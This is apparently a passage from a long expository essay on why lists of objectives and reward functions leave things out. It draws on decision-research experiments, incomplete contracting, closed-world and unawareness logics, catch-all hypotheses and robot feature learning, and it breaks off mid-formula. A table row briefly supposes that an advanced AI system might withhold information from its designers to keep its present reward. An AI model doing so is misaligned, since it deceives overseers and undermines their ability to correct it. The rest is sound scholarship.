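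The counts also depend on how finely the master list is divided. The internship list has separate entries for a better résumé, better chances of full-time offers and a well-respected employer. A student who had written "get a good job afterwards" could match that to all three, but if he matched it to only one, the other two counted as missing. An assistant that knew something about careers could probably have filled in those two, because they are means to an end he had already stated. The number of missing ends is therefore probably lower than the count in the table.

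Generous matching can instead make a list look more complete than it is. One student matched "has a multicultural and multidisciplinary group of coworkers" to an entry about meeting senior managers. Bond and colleagues believe the matching had this effect overall.

### Gaps in the master list

The researchers wrote the master lists themselves, drawing on brainstorming, discussion and students' suggestions. The first list had 28 entries, and on average 1.8 of each student's own objectives matched none of them. Three of these additions were popular enough that the researchers included them in the second experiment: the diversity of students and faculty, alumni support, and the school's ranking. Even a group of decision researchers had missed ranking, a fairly obvious consideration when choosing a business school.

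The researchers counted the objectives that a participant ticked on the master list but had not written down herself. This count leaves out any objective that mattered to her but was on neither list. As long as the ticks are genuine and the entries distinct, it is therefore a minimum for the number of objectives she omitted. A participant who ticked nothing new had recalled everything on the master list that mattered to her, but she could still have missed any number of objectives that the researchers had also missed.

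An experiment of this design can show that someone's list is incomplete, but never that it is complete. Seagate's list of 39 objectives may also be incomplete, since all twelve executives may have overlooked another objective.

### Why people miss their own objectives

*Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010) proposes two reasons people leave out objectives: they think too narrowly, considering only some kinds of objective, and too shallowly, giving too little thought even to those kinds.

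The idea came partly from a survey in which 94 students listed their objectives in choosing a poster, saw a list of 36 possible objectives, and then explained why they had missed so many. Of the 78 usable answers, 49% described narrow thinking and 36% shallow thinking. People's explanations of their own lapses are not strong evidence, particularly when they have just read in the question that such lapses are common.

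In the paper, Bond and colleagues also reanalysed the 2008 data. They divided each master list into four categories and ranked the categories separately for each student by how many objectives the student had recalled from each. The full-time students choosing a school recalled an average of 2.60 objectives from their top category and 0.58 from their bottom one. If each student had recalled the same share of every category, the averages would have been 1.84 and 1.36. Bond and colleagues take the wider gap as a strong sign of narrow thinking.

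However, ranking the categories in this way produces a gap even when recall is random. Suppose a student ticks fourteen objectives, divided four, four, three and three among the categories, and recalls a random six of them. On average, she will recall about 2.5 objectives from her best category and about 0.6 from her worst, which is very close to what the students did. The reanalysis therefore adds little to the case for narrow thinking.

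The paper's three new experiments are more informative because they tested a remedy for each fault. In the first, twenty doctoral students listed an average of 7.25 objectives for choosing a dissertation topic, then added another 4.5 after seeing headings such as "personal objectives after graduating". Their first attempt had covered 9.6 of the objectives they ticked on the master list, and the additions covered another 2.9, an improvement of about 30%. The students recognised more than nine others only when they saw them on the list. There was no control group, so the gain may have come from the headings or simply from having a second try.

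The second experiment separated the two by giving help at the outset. It divided 158 MBA students into three groups. One received a blank page, one a page with category headings, and one a page that began with four sample objectives. Students given headings wrote an average of 12.7 objectives, compared with 9.2 for those given a blank page, but both groups later recognised an average of 7.9 objectives they had missed. The headings had apparently led students to describe their objectives in more detail without covering a wider range.

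Seeing the samples did harm, and the group that saw them later recognised an average of 10.8 objectives they had missed. Memory researchers have found that seeing part of a list can make the rest harder to recall, and Bond and colleagues suspect something similar happened here. Three of the four samples concerned a school's reputation or ranking, so they were unlikely to have helped people think of cost or location.

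The third experiment targeted shallow thinking. After 295 MBA students had listed an average of 6.4 objectives for an internship, each received one of six prompts:

| Prompt | Average number added | Share who added any |
|---|---|---|
| Review your list and add anything you missed | 0.55 | 20.0% |
| Most people miss over half; add any more | 2.77 | 87.7% |
| The same warning; add at least three | 3.08 | 86.5% |
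| The same warning; add at least six | 3.90 | 94.0% |
| The same warning; add at least nine | 4.87 | 86.7% |
| The same warning, with four category headings | 3.56 | 81.4% |

The warning had by far the largest effect. Students with a target listed about 0.3 more objectives for each extra one requested, while adding headings to the warning had no statistically reliable further effect. Students rated the added objectives (7.23) almost as highly as their original ones (7.28). That comparison is less convincing than it looks, because the warning had told most of them that the objectives people miss are just as important as the ones they list.

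These results conflict slightly with the 2008 paper, which argued that lack of effort was not the problem. One of its reasons was that students who recalled few objectives did not then recognise more than others did. Yet a short paragraph of encouragement raised the share of people who added something from a fifth to almost nine tenths. People could evidently have thought of some of the missing objectives by trying harder, but not all of them, since they still recognised many more on the master list even after the successful prompts.

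An assistant that finishes by asking the traveller "Is there anything else?" uses a prompt close to the first one in the table. Four fifths of the students who received that prompt added nothing, although similar students who received the warning found several more objectives. Whether a principal says her list is finished may therefore depend a good deal on how the system asks. Bond and colleagues advise people to write their own list first, then try to double it, and only afterwards look at categories or anyone else's list.

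### Why contracts leave things out

Forgetting is only one way for an objective to go missing. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare the designer of a reward function with someone who draws up a contract. A complete contract would fix what the agent receives for every action in every state of the world. Economists and legal scholars have recognised for decades that nobody can routinely write one, and most of their reasons have a counterpart in AI:

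| Why a contract leaves something out | Counterpart in reward design |
|---|---|
| The parties cannot think of every circumstance | The designer does not foresee a side effect |
| Working out and drafting more terms costs too much | More design and engineering costs too much |
| Nobody can describe or verify the matter, or enforce the term cheaply | No known technique turns it into a reward the system can learn from |
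| The parties plan to renegotiate when they know more | The designer plans to revise the reward |
| The parties expect a court to fill the gap | The designer expects a third party to fill the gap |
| One party gains by keeping quiet | The designer withholds information to improve learning, or an advanced system withholds it to keep its present reward |

The students in the experiments mostly illustrate the first two rows, because they had nothing to hide and could put an objective into words once they thought of it. The traveller, by contrast, may have left out step-free access because her employer reads the bookings and she would rather not mention her knee. She may also want a hotel with a certain atmosphere that she has never managed to describe. Asking her for nine more objectives would do little to reveal either one.

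Leaving out an objective can even be better than including it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite work by the economists Holmström and Milgrom on paying an agent who has several tasks, only some of which can be measured. If a school pays teachers by test scores, they will spend more time on test practice and less on creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may produce better teaching. Similarly, if a designer can reward a self-driving car for speed but only poorly for cooperating with other drivers, it may be better to weaken the reward for speed. Sometimes dropping a measurable objective altogether improves the behaviour, even though it makes the specification less complete.

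The paper concludes that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". It bases this on analogy and a few examples, and doesn't measure how often anything is left out. The experiments on students partly measure this, at least for the first two rows.

Contracts that leave things out still work because people don't rely on the written terms alone. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield take an example from earlier work on AI safety, in which a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room and later finds a vase in its path. If its reward counts only boxes, it will knock the vase over. A worker paid by the box would walk around the vase, although her contract doesn't mention it, because she knows she might have to pay for the damage or lose her job, and would probably feel bad. Law and custom supply these unwritten obligations, which lawyers call *implied terms*.

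Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution to alignment will let systems draw on such norms from outside the reward function. They think writing all the norms down in advance is as impossible as writing a complete contract. Norms should work well for protecting vases, which most people don't want broken. They help less with one person's particular preference, such as the traveller's dislike of stairs, unless it is customary to ask about such things.

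### Language models as a source of objectives

Most decisions have no master list, but a language model can write one in seconds. In *ChatGPT vs. Experts*, Simon and Siebert tested how good such lists are. They took six published studies in which decision analysts had worked out objectives for an organisation or a public policy, and asked GPT-4o Mini for objectives in the same settings. For each setting, they used a one-line prompt and a longer one that explained what makes a good set of objectives. Simon and Siebert scored the twelve sets from 1 to 7 on nine properties, and at least one author from each original study reviewed the scores.

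The individual objectives were mostly sensible, with medians of 5 or more for being measurable, controllable and easy to understand, but the median for completeness was 2.75. The model left out the risk to rescuers and the effect on friends and relatives when evacuating a large building, and speed and comfort in automated driving. It scored much higher for completeness, 6 and 5.5, on energy decisions in a defence department, possibly because the experts had taken their objectives from public documents that may also have been in the model's training data.

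Asking for completeness made little difference. The longer prompt, which defined completeness and asked for it, raised the completeness score in only two of the six settings and lowered it in one. In two settings, Simon and Siebert also tried giving the model advice on how to think of objectives and an expert's criticism of its first attempt. Using both cut each list to six objectives, which reduced redundancy. Completeness rose from 3 to 4 in one setting and fell from 5 to 4.5 in the other.

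The standard here was the experts' own list, which is a master list like any other. In two settings the model proposed "scalability" as an objective and the experts did not. We can't tell from the comparison whether that entry was superfluous or the experts had overlooked it. Simon and Siebert did not score unaided people on the same scale, so a median of 2.75 doesn't mean that the model did worse than a typical person. Keeney judged both lists for building evacuation "better than most individuals could create", though not good enough for a serious analysis. All the scored sets came from one small model that is now long outdated. Brief checks with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-2 gave broadly similar results, but those models are now old too.

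Simon and Siebert avoided personal decisions because tastes differ too much for any reference list to be credible. The traveller's trip is a personal decision. A model could easily list step-free access among the things hotel guests care about, and she would probably recognise it at once, but only she can say whether it belongs on her own list. Simon and Siebert recommend that people brainstorm before seeing the model's suggestions, so that the suggestions don't anchor their thinking. This advice fits what happened to the students who received sample objectives.

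*LAMDA* uses language models to extract objectives from text rather than propose new ones. The method turns a written description of a decision into an influence diagram, a chart of the choices, uncertainties and values at stake. Its developers tested it on a new set of typical decision problems under risk, where it made better decisions than language models did on their own. They also applied it to discussions among disease-control experts about an imaginary pandemic. Success in these tests means that the method picks out what matters in the text it receives. If none of the experts mentioned an objective, the diagram may well omit it.

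## What it would take to know that nothing is missing

Checklists, prompts and language models can all add objectives to a list. Knowing that the list is complete takes something else: a good reason to believe that nothing outside it matters. The argument that an AI system will rarely have such a reason goes like this:

1. A list is complete only if nothing outside it matters to the principal, for the chosen range of situations and level of detail.
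2. A system that knows its list is complete therefore has grounds for a claim about everything outside the list, including things that neither it nor the principal has thought of.
3. Those grounds can come from stipulation, from derivation, from the principal's word, or from a search that found nothing more.
4. Stipulation works only if someone has the authority to settle what matters, and derivation only if someone already has a rule that covers everything that matters.
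5. The principal's word and a search work only if a missing objective would probably have come to light.
6. In many of the tasks that people give to AI systems, none of these conditions holds.

If all six statements are true, a system given one of those tasks cannot know that its list is complete. This conclusion doesn't require knowledge to be certain. A woman can know that there is no piano in her kitchen without checking for one hidden behind a false wall, because a piano there would be easy to notice. The question is whether a missing objective would be nearly as easy to notice.

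There may be more than four kinds of ground, since nothing guarantees that this list is complete either. But other candidates seem to reduce to these four. For example, an expert who vouches for a list has presumably searched for missing objectives, and a designer who declares it finished is either stipulating that or guessing.

### Stipulation, derivation and the principal's word

In chess, a list of objectives can be complete by stipulation, because the rules define every possible result. A game can end only in a win, a draw or a loss, so a program that prefers them in that order has every objective the game contains.

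But the list is complete only for the game, since the rules that define winning don't cover a person's reasons for playing. A father playing his young daughter may want a close match that ends before bedtime, and a program that beats her in twelve moves serves him badly.

An employer could make a similar rule for travel. If an auditor's only task is to check whether bookings obey a policy on price, arrival time and hotel rating, those three items are the whole list. The traveller with the bad knee can also tell her assistant to consider only those three things, and it will then know exactly what she told it to consider. But judged by what she would prefer if she knew all the facts, the list still lacks step-free access.

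Derivation works when a rule already covers everything that matters. Suppose the objective is to minimise what a company pays for a trip, and the company records every payment under one of four categories: fares, rooms, meals and local transport. An assistant can derive a list of four costs and know that it is complete, because every payment falls into one of the categories. It could not do the same with "make the trip comfortable", because nobody has a set of categories that covers everything that makes a trip comfortable. Derivation can therefore show that a list is complete only if someone already knows that the rule is complete.

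A principal who says "That's all I care about" may be giving an instruction, which is a stipulation and has the limits just described. The principal may also be making a report, which can be false. The traveller knows her own preferences better than anyone else does, but she may not recall them all when asked. The business students were also reporting on themselves, and they left out half of their objectives. The traveller's report also covers things she has never considered, and she has no special authority on those yet.

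### The closed-world assumption

The remaining reason to believe the list is complete is that a search found nothing more. Computer scientists have studied a strict version of this inference since the 1970s. A flight database lists the cities each flight connects, but not the cities it doesn't connect. Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, considered a user who finds no entry for Air Canada flight 103 from Vancouver to Toulouse and concludes that it doesn't fly there. The user has made the *closed-world assumption*, which treats any basic statement as false if it doesn't follow from the database. Under the *open-world assumption*, a statement is unknown if neither it nor its negation follows from the database.

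Reiter illustrates the difference with a school that has four teachers, three students and four recorded facts about who teaches whom. No entry links teachers c and d to student B. When asked who does not teach B, an open-world system returns no names because it cannot prove that anyone doesn't, while a closed-world system returns c and d. The school has twelve possible teacher-student pairs, so the open-world database would need eight more entries to record who does not teach whom. In larger databases, negative facts usually outnumber positive ones by far more.

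Reiter wrote that leaving negative facts implicit "presumes total knowledge about the domain being represented". He thought that most applications warranted this assumption, and he was surely right about airlines. An airline decides which flights exist and has every reason to record them all, so if a search of its records doesn't find a flight, we can reliably conclude that there isn't one. But nobody keeps a comparable record of what a traveller cares about.

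A reward function applies the closed-world assumption numerically. The assistant's weighted sum includes only price, arrival time and rating, so every other attribute effectively has a weight of zero.

Closing the world can produce a contradiction. Suppose the assistant's only note about the traveller's comfort is "minds either stairs or noise". The assistant cannot prove that she minds stairs, so it concludes that she doesn't. It concludes the same about noise, and together the two conclusions contradict the note. Reiter proved that this never happens in a consistent *Horn* database, which may contain plain facts, denials, and rules that each have a single definite conclusion, but no statement of the form "one or the other".

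A plain list of objectives is a Horn database, so assuming that anything not on the list is not an objective is always consistent, even when the list is incomplete. An assistant therefore cannot find a missing objective by checking its conclusions against one another.

The assumption also applies only to statements that the database has the vocabulary to express. If the assistant has a term for steps, the assumption leads it to conclude that the traveller doesn't mind them. If it has no such term, it concludes nothing about steps, but it still makes the same bookings.

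### If I had an older brother, I would know

People can draw reliable conclusions from what they don't know. In *Knowledge Representation and Natural-Language Semantics*, Moore (1985) gave the example of his belief that he had no older brother. He believed that he would know about an older brother if he had one, and he knew of none, so he concluded that he had none. Nobody had told him this, and he hadn't pieced it together from evidence.

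Moore called this *autoepistemic* reasoning, meaning reasoning about one's own knowledge or beliefs. In his notation, LP means "I believe P". The argument is:

- P → LP (if P were true, I would believe it);
- not LP (I don't believe it);
- therefore not P.

He contrasted it with *default* reasoning, which draws a plausible conclusion from inconclusive evidence. Someone who believes that most graduates of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology are eldest sons might conclude that Moore, a graduate, probably had no older brother. That conclusion could be false even if the belief about graduates is true. The autoepistemic argument is valid, so its conclusion can be false only if a premise is false.

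The assistant's version would be: "If anything else mattered to her, I would know. I know of nothing else. So nothing else matters." This is as valid as Moore's argument, but its first premise is false because the assistant has only a booking form to go on. Moore had parents, relatives and family photographs, any of which would normally have revealed a brother.

The two kinds of reasoning also call for different responses to a surprise. Moore pointed out that people who believe they already know every bird that cannot fly must give up that belief if they accept a new example. If the traveller now mentions her knee, an assistant that relied on the default that customers usually say what matters to them can record an exception and keep the default. But if the assistant relied on "I would know", adding step-free access and declaring the list complete again would mean relying on a premise that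 has already failed once.

Most real cases fall between a brother and a knee, and a little probability helps with them. Let m be the probability, before a search, that an objective is missing. Let d be the probability that the search would reveal a missing objective if there were one. Assuming that the search never reports an objective that doesn't matter, the probability that something is missing after it finds nothing is

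m(1 − d) / (1 − md)

A search that finds no missing objective is stronger evidence that the list is complete if the search was likely to find one that was missing. Suppose there is a 50% chance, before the search, that an objective is missing. If the search had a 95% chance of finding a missing objective, finding nothing lowers the probability that one is missing to about 5%. If the search had only a 20% chance, the probability falls to 44%, and if it had no chance, the probability stays at 50%.

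The internship prompts that Bond and colleagues tested give a rough estimate of d for the question "Is there anything else?" If the students' additions after the warning were genuine, at least 88% of students had left something out. The plain request drew additions from only 20%, so it would have revealed an omission in at most 23% of the cases where there was one. If m starts at 90%, a "no" to the plain request lowers the probability of an omission only to about 87%. The estimate could be off by a good deal, since the warning may have encouraged padding, but a bare "no" is clearly weak evidence that nothing is missing.

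A single value of d can also mislead, because searches are better at finding some things than others. Asking the traveller again may often reveal an objective she forgot, but seldom one she is hiding from her employer. It will almost never reveal an objective for which she has no concept, so her silence is very weak evidence that no such objective exists.

### Possibilities that nobody has thought of

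To be *unaware* of a possibility is to have no concept of it, which is different from thinking it unlikely. In *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998) give the example of someone who has a house built and doesn't foresee that city regulations will forbid the driveway where he wants it. The example came from Hart, who had never thought of that possibility when his own house was built.

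Economists usually represent what an agent knows with a *state space* Ω, the set of all ways the world might be. An *event* is a set of states, such as all those in which it rains. K(E) is the set of states in which the agent knows E has happened, and U(E) is the set in which she is unaware of E. ¬ means "not".

Dekel and colleagues use a Sherlock Holmes story to show why some people expected this framework to handle unawareness. A human intruder makes the dog bark, and a canine intruder makes the cat howl. One night there is no intruder and both animals are quiet, but Watson draws no conclusion from the silence and still considers all three states possible. He doesn't know whether a man broke in. He also doesn't know that he doesn't know, because for all he can tell, he is in the state where the dog barked and he does know. He therefore seems unaware of the possibility that a man broke in.

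If being unaware of an event means having no knowledge of it at any level, then on the quiet night Watson is unaware of the human intruder. But in the same model he is aware that he is unaware of the intruder. This is a problem because, although he might well suspect that he has overlooked something, he can hardly know which thing he has never thought of.

Dekel and colleagues therefore proposed three axioms for any reasonable account of unawareness:

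- *Plausibility*: U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K¬K(E). An agent who is unaware of E doesn't know E, and doesn't know that she doesn't know it.
- *KU introspection*: KU(E) = ∅. She never knows that she is unaware of E in particular.
- *AU introspection*: U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)). If she is unaware of E, she is also unaware of being unaware of it.

Standard models usually add *necessitation*, K(Ω) = Ω, which means the agent always knows that the true state is in the space. Dekel and colleagues proved that the three axioms and necessitation together imply U(E) = ∅ for every E, so the agent is never unaware of anything.

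If she is unaware of E in some state, then by AU introspection she is also unaware of U(E) there, so by plausibility she doesn't know that she doesn't know U(E). But by KU introspection, "she doesn't know U(E)" is true in every state, so it is the same event as Ω. She therefore doesn't know Ω, which contradicts necessitation, so there can be no state in which she is unaware of E.

Giving up necessitation doesn't help much. Standard models also assume *monotonicity*, which means that an agent who knows one event knows everything it implies. Under the three axioms and monotonicity, an agent who is unaware of even one event knows nothing. Dropping both necessitation and monotonicity does leave room for unawareness, as Dekel and colleagues show with a three-state example. They then add a modest requirement, *weak necessitation*, which says that anyone who is aware of a statement knows the obvious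 truths about it, such as that it implies itself. With this requirement, an agent who is unaware of one thing is again unaware of everything and knows nothing.

Dekel and colleagues trace the trouble to the use of each state in these models as both the analyst's full description of a way the world might be and the agent's own description. But a person who has never thought of city regulations has no states in mind that mention them. Dekel and colleagues sketch a repair in which the agent's states are less complete than the analyst's, so that some statements are neither true nor false in the agent's states.

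Rathke (2023) disputes the result in *On the state-space model of unawareness*. He argues that an agent with any real unawareness violates necessitation, so nobody can use necessitation to refute the standard model, and he proposes a revised version of the property. Rejecting only full necessitation would not avoid the second theorem, which uses just the weak form. *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016) denies that the theorems establish what they are claimed to. It distinguishes three notions of awareness and argues that standard spaces may fail for one of them but can model the other two quite simply.

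The dispute is partly about what to call unawareness, and the result is useful to AI designers however it is settled. Many systems that learn preferences distribute probability over a fixed set of candidate reward functions. The whole set gets a probability of 1, which is the numerical counterpart of K(Ω) = Ω. Such a system can be very unsure which candidate is right, but it cannot represent the possibility that none of them is.

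### Knowing that something is missing without knowing what

A doctor who refers a patient to a cancer specialist knows the specialist has heard of treatments she hasn't. She cannot name one, because if she could, she would be aware of it. Halpern and Rêgo give this example in *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness*, where they build a logic that can express her state of mind.

They started from earlier work by Fagin and Halpern, which separates two kinds of knowledge. An agent *implicitly* knows whatever is true in every world she considers possible. She *explicitly* knows it if she is also aware of it. Halpern and Rêgo write Aφ for "the agent is aware of φ" and Xφ for "the agent explicitly knows φ", and they add variables that stand for statements. The order of the symbols then makes all the difference:

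- X(∃x ¬Ax): she knows that there is something of which she is unaware.
- ∃x X(¬Ax): there is some particular thing of which she knows she is unaware.

The doctor satisfies the upper formula, but nobody can satisfy the lower one if, as is commonly assumed, being aware of a statement requires being aware of every basic statement inside it. To know explicitly that she is unaware of treatment q, the doctor would have to be aware of the sentence "I am unaware of q", and therefore of q.

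An AI system can therefore know that its list of objectives is probably missing something without having an example of what is missing. The doctor likewise knows this because specialists exist, and an assistant might know it because people often omit objectives.

Halpern and Rêgo (2009), in *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness Revisited*, point out a flaw in the logic. Under standard assumptions, an agent could not be uncertain whether she was aware of everything. Every world in the model used the same language, and the agent was aware of the same statements in every world she considered possible. "I am aware of everything" was therefore true in all of those worlds or false in all of them, so she always knew whether it was true.

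Giving each world its own language fixes this flaw. Suppose one world's language covers only price, arrival time and rating, while another's also covers step-free access. The assistant is aware of the same three attributes in both worlds, so its awareness is complete only in the first, and it cannot tell which world it is in. Board and Chung independently found the same flaw and fixed it the same way.

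This closely matches the position of an assistant that serves both the woman with the bad knee and her colleague who likes stairs. The logic shows that the assistant's uncertainty makes sense, but it doesn't assign a probability to each world.

### Confidence in the best hypothesis

Probabilities can make a list of objectives look more complete than it is. Suppose the assistant watches the traveller choose ten times between a cheaper hotel with steps at the door and a more expensive one without steps. She picks the more expensive hotel eight times. The assistant has no record of steps and considers two explanations. "Wants a low price" predicts that she will pick the more expensive hotel 20% of the time, since even thrifty people sometimes spend more, and "wants a high rating" predicts 60%.

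If the choices are independent, the probability of the sequence that the assistant saw is:

- under "wants a low price", 0.2⁸ × 0.8² ≈ 0.0000016;
- under "wants a high rating", 0.6⁸ × 0.4² ≈ 0.0027.

The second number is about 1,640 times the first. Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence, multiplies the initial odds by this ratio. If the two explanations were equally probable at first, "wants a high rating" now has a probability of about 99.9%.

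Both explanations are wrong, because the traveller was avoiding stairs. The next time a highly rated hotel has a staircase, the assistant will book it with great confidence. Its 99.9% measures only how well one explanation did against the other, not how either would have done against an explanation that nobody supplied. If "avoids stairs" had been a third candidate from the start, with equal initial probability and a prediction of 80%, the same ten choices would have given it a probability of 71% and "wants a high rating" 29%.

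Checking how well its leading hypothesis fits the data wouldn't help the assistant much here. If the traveller did choose by rating, there would be about a 17% chance that she would pick the more expensive hotel at least eight times out of ten, which is too high to cast doubt on that hypothesis.

### Adding "something else"

An obvious remedy is to add the missing possibility to the list without describing it. The philosopher Abner Shimony called this the *catch-all hypothesis*, which is that none of the named hypotheses is true. The worry behind it dates back to at least 1962. In a discussion published that year and reproduced in *The “catch-all” factor* (Barnard, 2015), the statistician G. A. Barnard told his colleague Savage that probabilities add up to one only if they cover all possibilities, and that nobody can list every hypothesis that might explain a set of data.

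Suppose the assistant gives "something else matters" a prior probability of 1% and splits the rest equally between price and rating. To update this catch-all, it needs to know how likely a choice of the more expensive hotel would be if something else did matter. If that likelihood is 80%, the ten choices raise the catch-all's probability to about 5%, but if it is 50%, they lower it to below 1%. The same choices can therefore be evidence for or against an omission, depending on a number the assistant has to make up.

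Salmon, in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science*, considers this difficulty fatal. The catch-all contains every hypothesis that nobody has thought of. Some of these would predict the evidence perfectly and others would rule it out, and we can't average over them without knowing what they are. He argues that, for scientific theories, this would require guessing the future history of science.

He is more sympathetic to Shimony's advice about the prior. Experience shows that science is hard and that the right theory has often been one that nobody had conceived at the time. Shimony therefore recommended fairly low priors for the named hypotheses and a fairly high one for the catch-all. Applied to the hotels, this makes a large difference, but it doesn't remove the dependence on the made-up number:

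| Prior of the catch-all and evidence | If it predicts the dearer hotel 80% of the time | If it predicts the dearer hotel 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, ten choices | 4.8% | 0.7% |
| 50%, ten choices | 83% | 42% |
| 1%, a hundred choices (80 dearer) | 99.5% | less than one in a million |

The last row is the most troubling because two assistants that disagree about what "something else" predicts can start from the same 1%, see the same hundred choices, and end up almost certain of opposite conclusions. Bayesians often reassure critics that the choice of prior hardly matters given enough evidence, but Salmon notes that this holds only if people agree on what each hypothesis predicts.

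Shimony's argument for a high prior also drew criticism. In *Vindication* (Shimony), a reply to the philosopher Paul Teller, he conceded that he had probably been wrong to separate sharply the part of his justification that came before experience from the part that used it. He still maintained that experience alone could not provide the whole justification. For objectives, experience at least supplies a better prior than 1%. Most people who make a list leave something out, so a prior of 50% or more that something is missing seems reasonable for a list written in one sitting. We have no comparable experience to tell us what the missing objective would predict about a particular pair of hotels.

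Salmon's own solution is to leave the catch-all out. To choose between two named hypotheses, we need only the ratio of their probabilities, and the catch-all cancels out of that ratio. For the hotels, the ratio stays at the 1,640 to 1 calculated above, whatever anyone thinks about "something else". Salmon states that such ratios only compare theories and don't evaluate any one of them.

That may be enough for a scientist choosing which theory to work with, but it doesn't help with completeness, because the cancelled term is the one that represents an omission. Salmon's history of optics illustrates the danger. In the 1830s the wave theory of light was far ahead of the particle theory. David Brewster admitted its successes but still thought it false, partly because it could not explain why some gases block very narrow bands of colour and let the neighbouring colours through. The particle theory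 couldn't explain this either. Salmon says that, with hindsight, the catch-all was looking very strong. The explanation came only with twentieth-century physics.

The catch-all is more useful when every named hypothesis predicts badly. Suppose the assistant had considered only "wants a low price" and had given "something else" the remaining 1%. After the ten choices, the catch-all would have a probability of 98% if it predicts the more expensive hotel 80% of the time, and 86% if it predicts it 50% of the time. The made-up prediction rate hardly matters here, because almost any guess does better than a hypothesis that gives the cheaper hotel an 80% chance each time. When "wants a high rating" is also on the list, that hypothesis predicts the choices fairly well, and the catch-all's probability again depends on a guess.

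## Signs that an objective is missing

Robotics researchers have built tests that check whether every explanation available to a system predicts a person's behaviour badly. Most of these tests use a robot arm that carries a cup across a table while a person corrects the arm by hand.

### Corrections that fit nothing on the list

Suppose a robot arm carrying a cup passes close to a woman, and she pushes the arm away. The robot has an attribute for height above the table but none for distance from people. Her push also lowers the arm slightly, so the robot infers that she wants it lower and carries the cup closer to the table from then on. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, trace this mistake to methods that compare hypotheses only with one another and don't account for the possibility that all of them are wrong. The hotel assistant made the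 same mistake.

Their remedy uses a standard model of human choice, which treats people as *noisily rational*. They tend to choose better options but sometimes choose worse ones. The probability that a person chooses option x is

P(x) = e^(βR(x)) / Σ e^(βR(y))

where R gives the reward of an option and the sum runs over all the available options y. The parameter β, which is never negative, sets how closely choices follow reward. If two options differ in reward by 1, the person picks the better one 50% of the time when β is 0, 73% of the time when β is 1, and 99% of the time when β is 5.

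Bobu and colleagues treat β as a measure of how well the robot's attributes explain a person's behavior, although a low β would normally describe a careless person. If no weighting of the known attributes makes her push on the robot's arm look sensible, the estimate of β is low and she seems to act at random. People seldom push robot arms at random, so she probably wants something for which the robot has no attribute.

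To get an estimate in real time, the robot assumes that people push no harder than they need to. It works out the smallest push, u*, that would have changed the known attributes in the same way, and compares it with the actual push, u:

β̂ = k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here k is the number of directions in which the person can push, and ‖u‖² is the sum of the squared forces in those directions. In a simplified case with two directions, a woman who wants the arm lower pushes it down with a force of 1 and, by accident, sideways with a force of 0.3. A straight push of 1 would have lowered the arm just as much, so the difference in ‖u‖² is 0.09 and β̂ is about 11. If she instead wants the arm away from her body, she might push it sideways with a force of 5 and down with a force of 1. The difference is then 25, and β̂ is 0.04. We can tell from this low β̂ that the push was a very poor way to lower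 the arm, but not what the push was for.

In a first test, twelve people each corrected a moving robot arm's distance from the table, its distance from them, or the tilt of its cup. The researchers calculated what β̂ would have been if the robot's list of objectives had included some of these attributes and not others. The estimates were significantly higher when the list included the attribute that the person was correcting, and close to zero when it didn't. But the estimates for listed attributes varied widely, because people differ in how well they push. A low β̂ can therefore come from a clumsy correction of a listed attribute or from an accidental bump.

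For this reason the robot converts β̂ into a probability that the push concerned something on its list, rather than treating a low estimate as proof. The lower that probability, the less the robot learns from the push. Twelve participants tried this method and an older one that learned fully from every push. When they corrected an attribute missing from the robot's list, the newer method kept the arm significantly closer to the path they wanted. The two methods did equally well when the attribute was on the list.

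The cautious robot avoids learning something false, but it still passes too close to the woman. It has evidence that an objective is missing but cannot tell which one.

### Asking to be taught something new

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021), the robot asks the person to teach it a new attribute when β̂ falls below a threshold. She can do this without naming the attribute, by moving the robot's arm from a place where the attribute is strong to a place where it is weak. To teach distance from a laptop, for example, she starts with the cup over the laptop and moves it away until she is comfortable.

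The attribute should fall steadily along this path, so any two points on the path give a comparison. A path of 39 points, the average length in the experiments, gives 741 comparisons. A neural network learns from these comparisons to assign every state a value for the new attribute. The robot adds the attribute to its list with a weight of zero, then uses the push that it couldn't explain to adjust the weight.

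The researchers compared this method with one that learns a whole reward function from demonstrations, without learning any attribute separately. In each of three tasks, an expert taught a robot that started without one attribute that mattered: distance from a laptop, height above the table, or a person's personal space. The new method came closer to the true reward function regardless of the amount of data. Its errors shrank as the data grew, while the other method's errors showed no such trend.

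Twelve people new to the method then taught the same three attributes in a simulator. Their versions were much closer in quality to the expert's than to a random function. Rewards built on them were still more accurate than those from the older method, even though that method had expert demonstrations on a real arm.

This is real progress on omissions, because the robot learns an attribute that nobody had put on its list. But the test with ordinary users was easier than real life, because Bobu and colleagues told them which attributes to teach. The researchers note that nobody has yet tested whether people can teach an attribute they know only implicitly, and they doubt that people would know how to teach something as abstract as comfort. The new attribute must also depend on what the robot already records, which in these experiments was the positions of its joints and of nearby objects,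 and the orientation of its hand. Someone who dislikes the noise of the motor therefore couldn't teach the robot about noise by moving its arm.

*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022), a longer version of the work, argues that a more flexible reward function doesn't make up for attributes that nobody listed. The attributes a reward function takes as input limit what the robot can learn to value, whether the function is a weighted sum or a neural network. In this version, a person can also teach the robot every attribute, starting from an empty list. The robot then did better than the older method most of the time, though the results were less clear when novices had taught the attributes in simulation.

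### Attributes that people neglect

People may also fail to convey an objective even when the robot has an attribute for it. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes someone who shows a robot how to carry coffee. She keeps the cup upright every time but passes a laptop at varying distances. She may not care about the laptop, or she may have been too busy with the cup to think about it.

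Their model gives each attribute its own β. The probability of a path τ is proportional to

exp(β₁θ₁φ₁(τ) + β₂θ₂φ₂(τ) + … + βₖθₖφₖ(τ))

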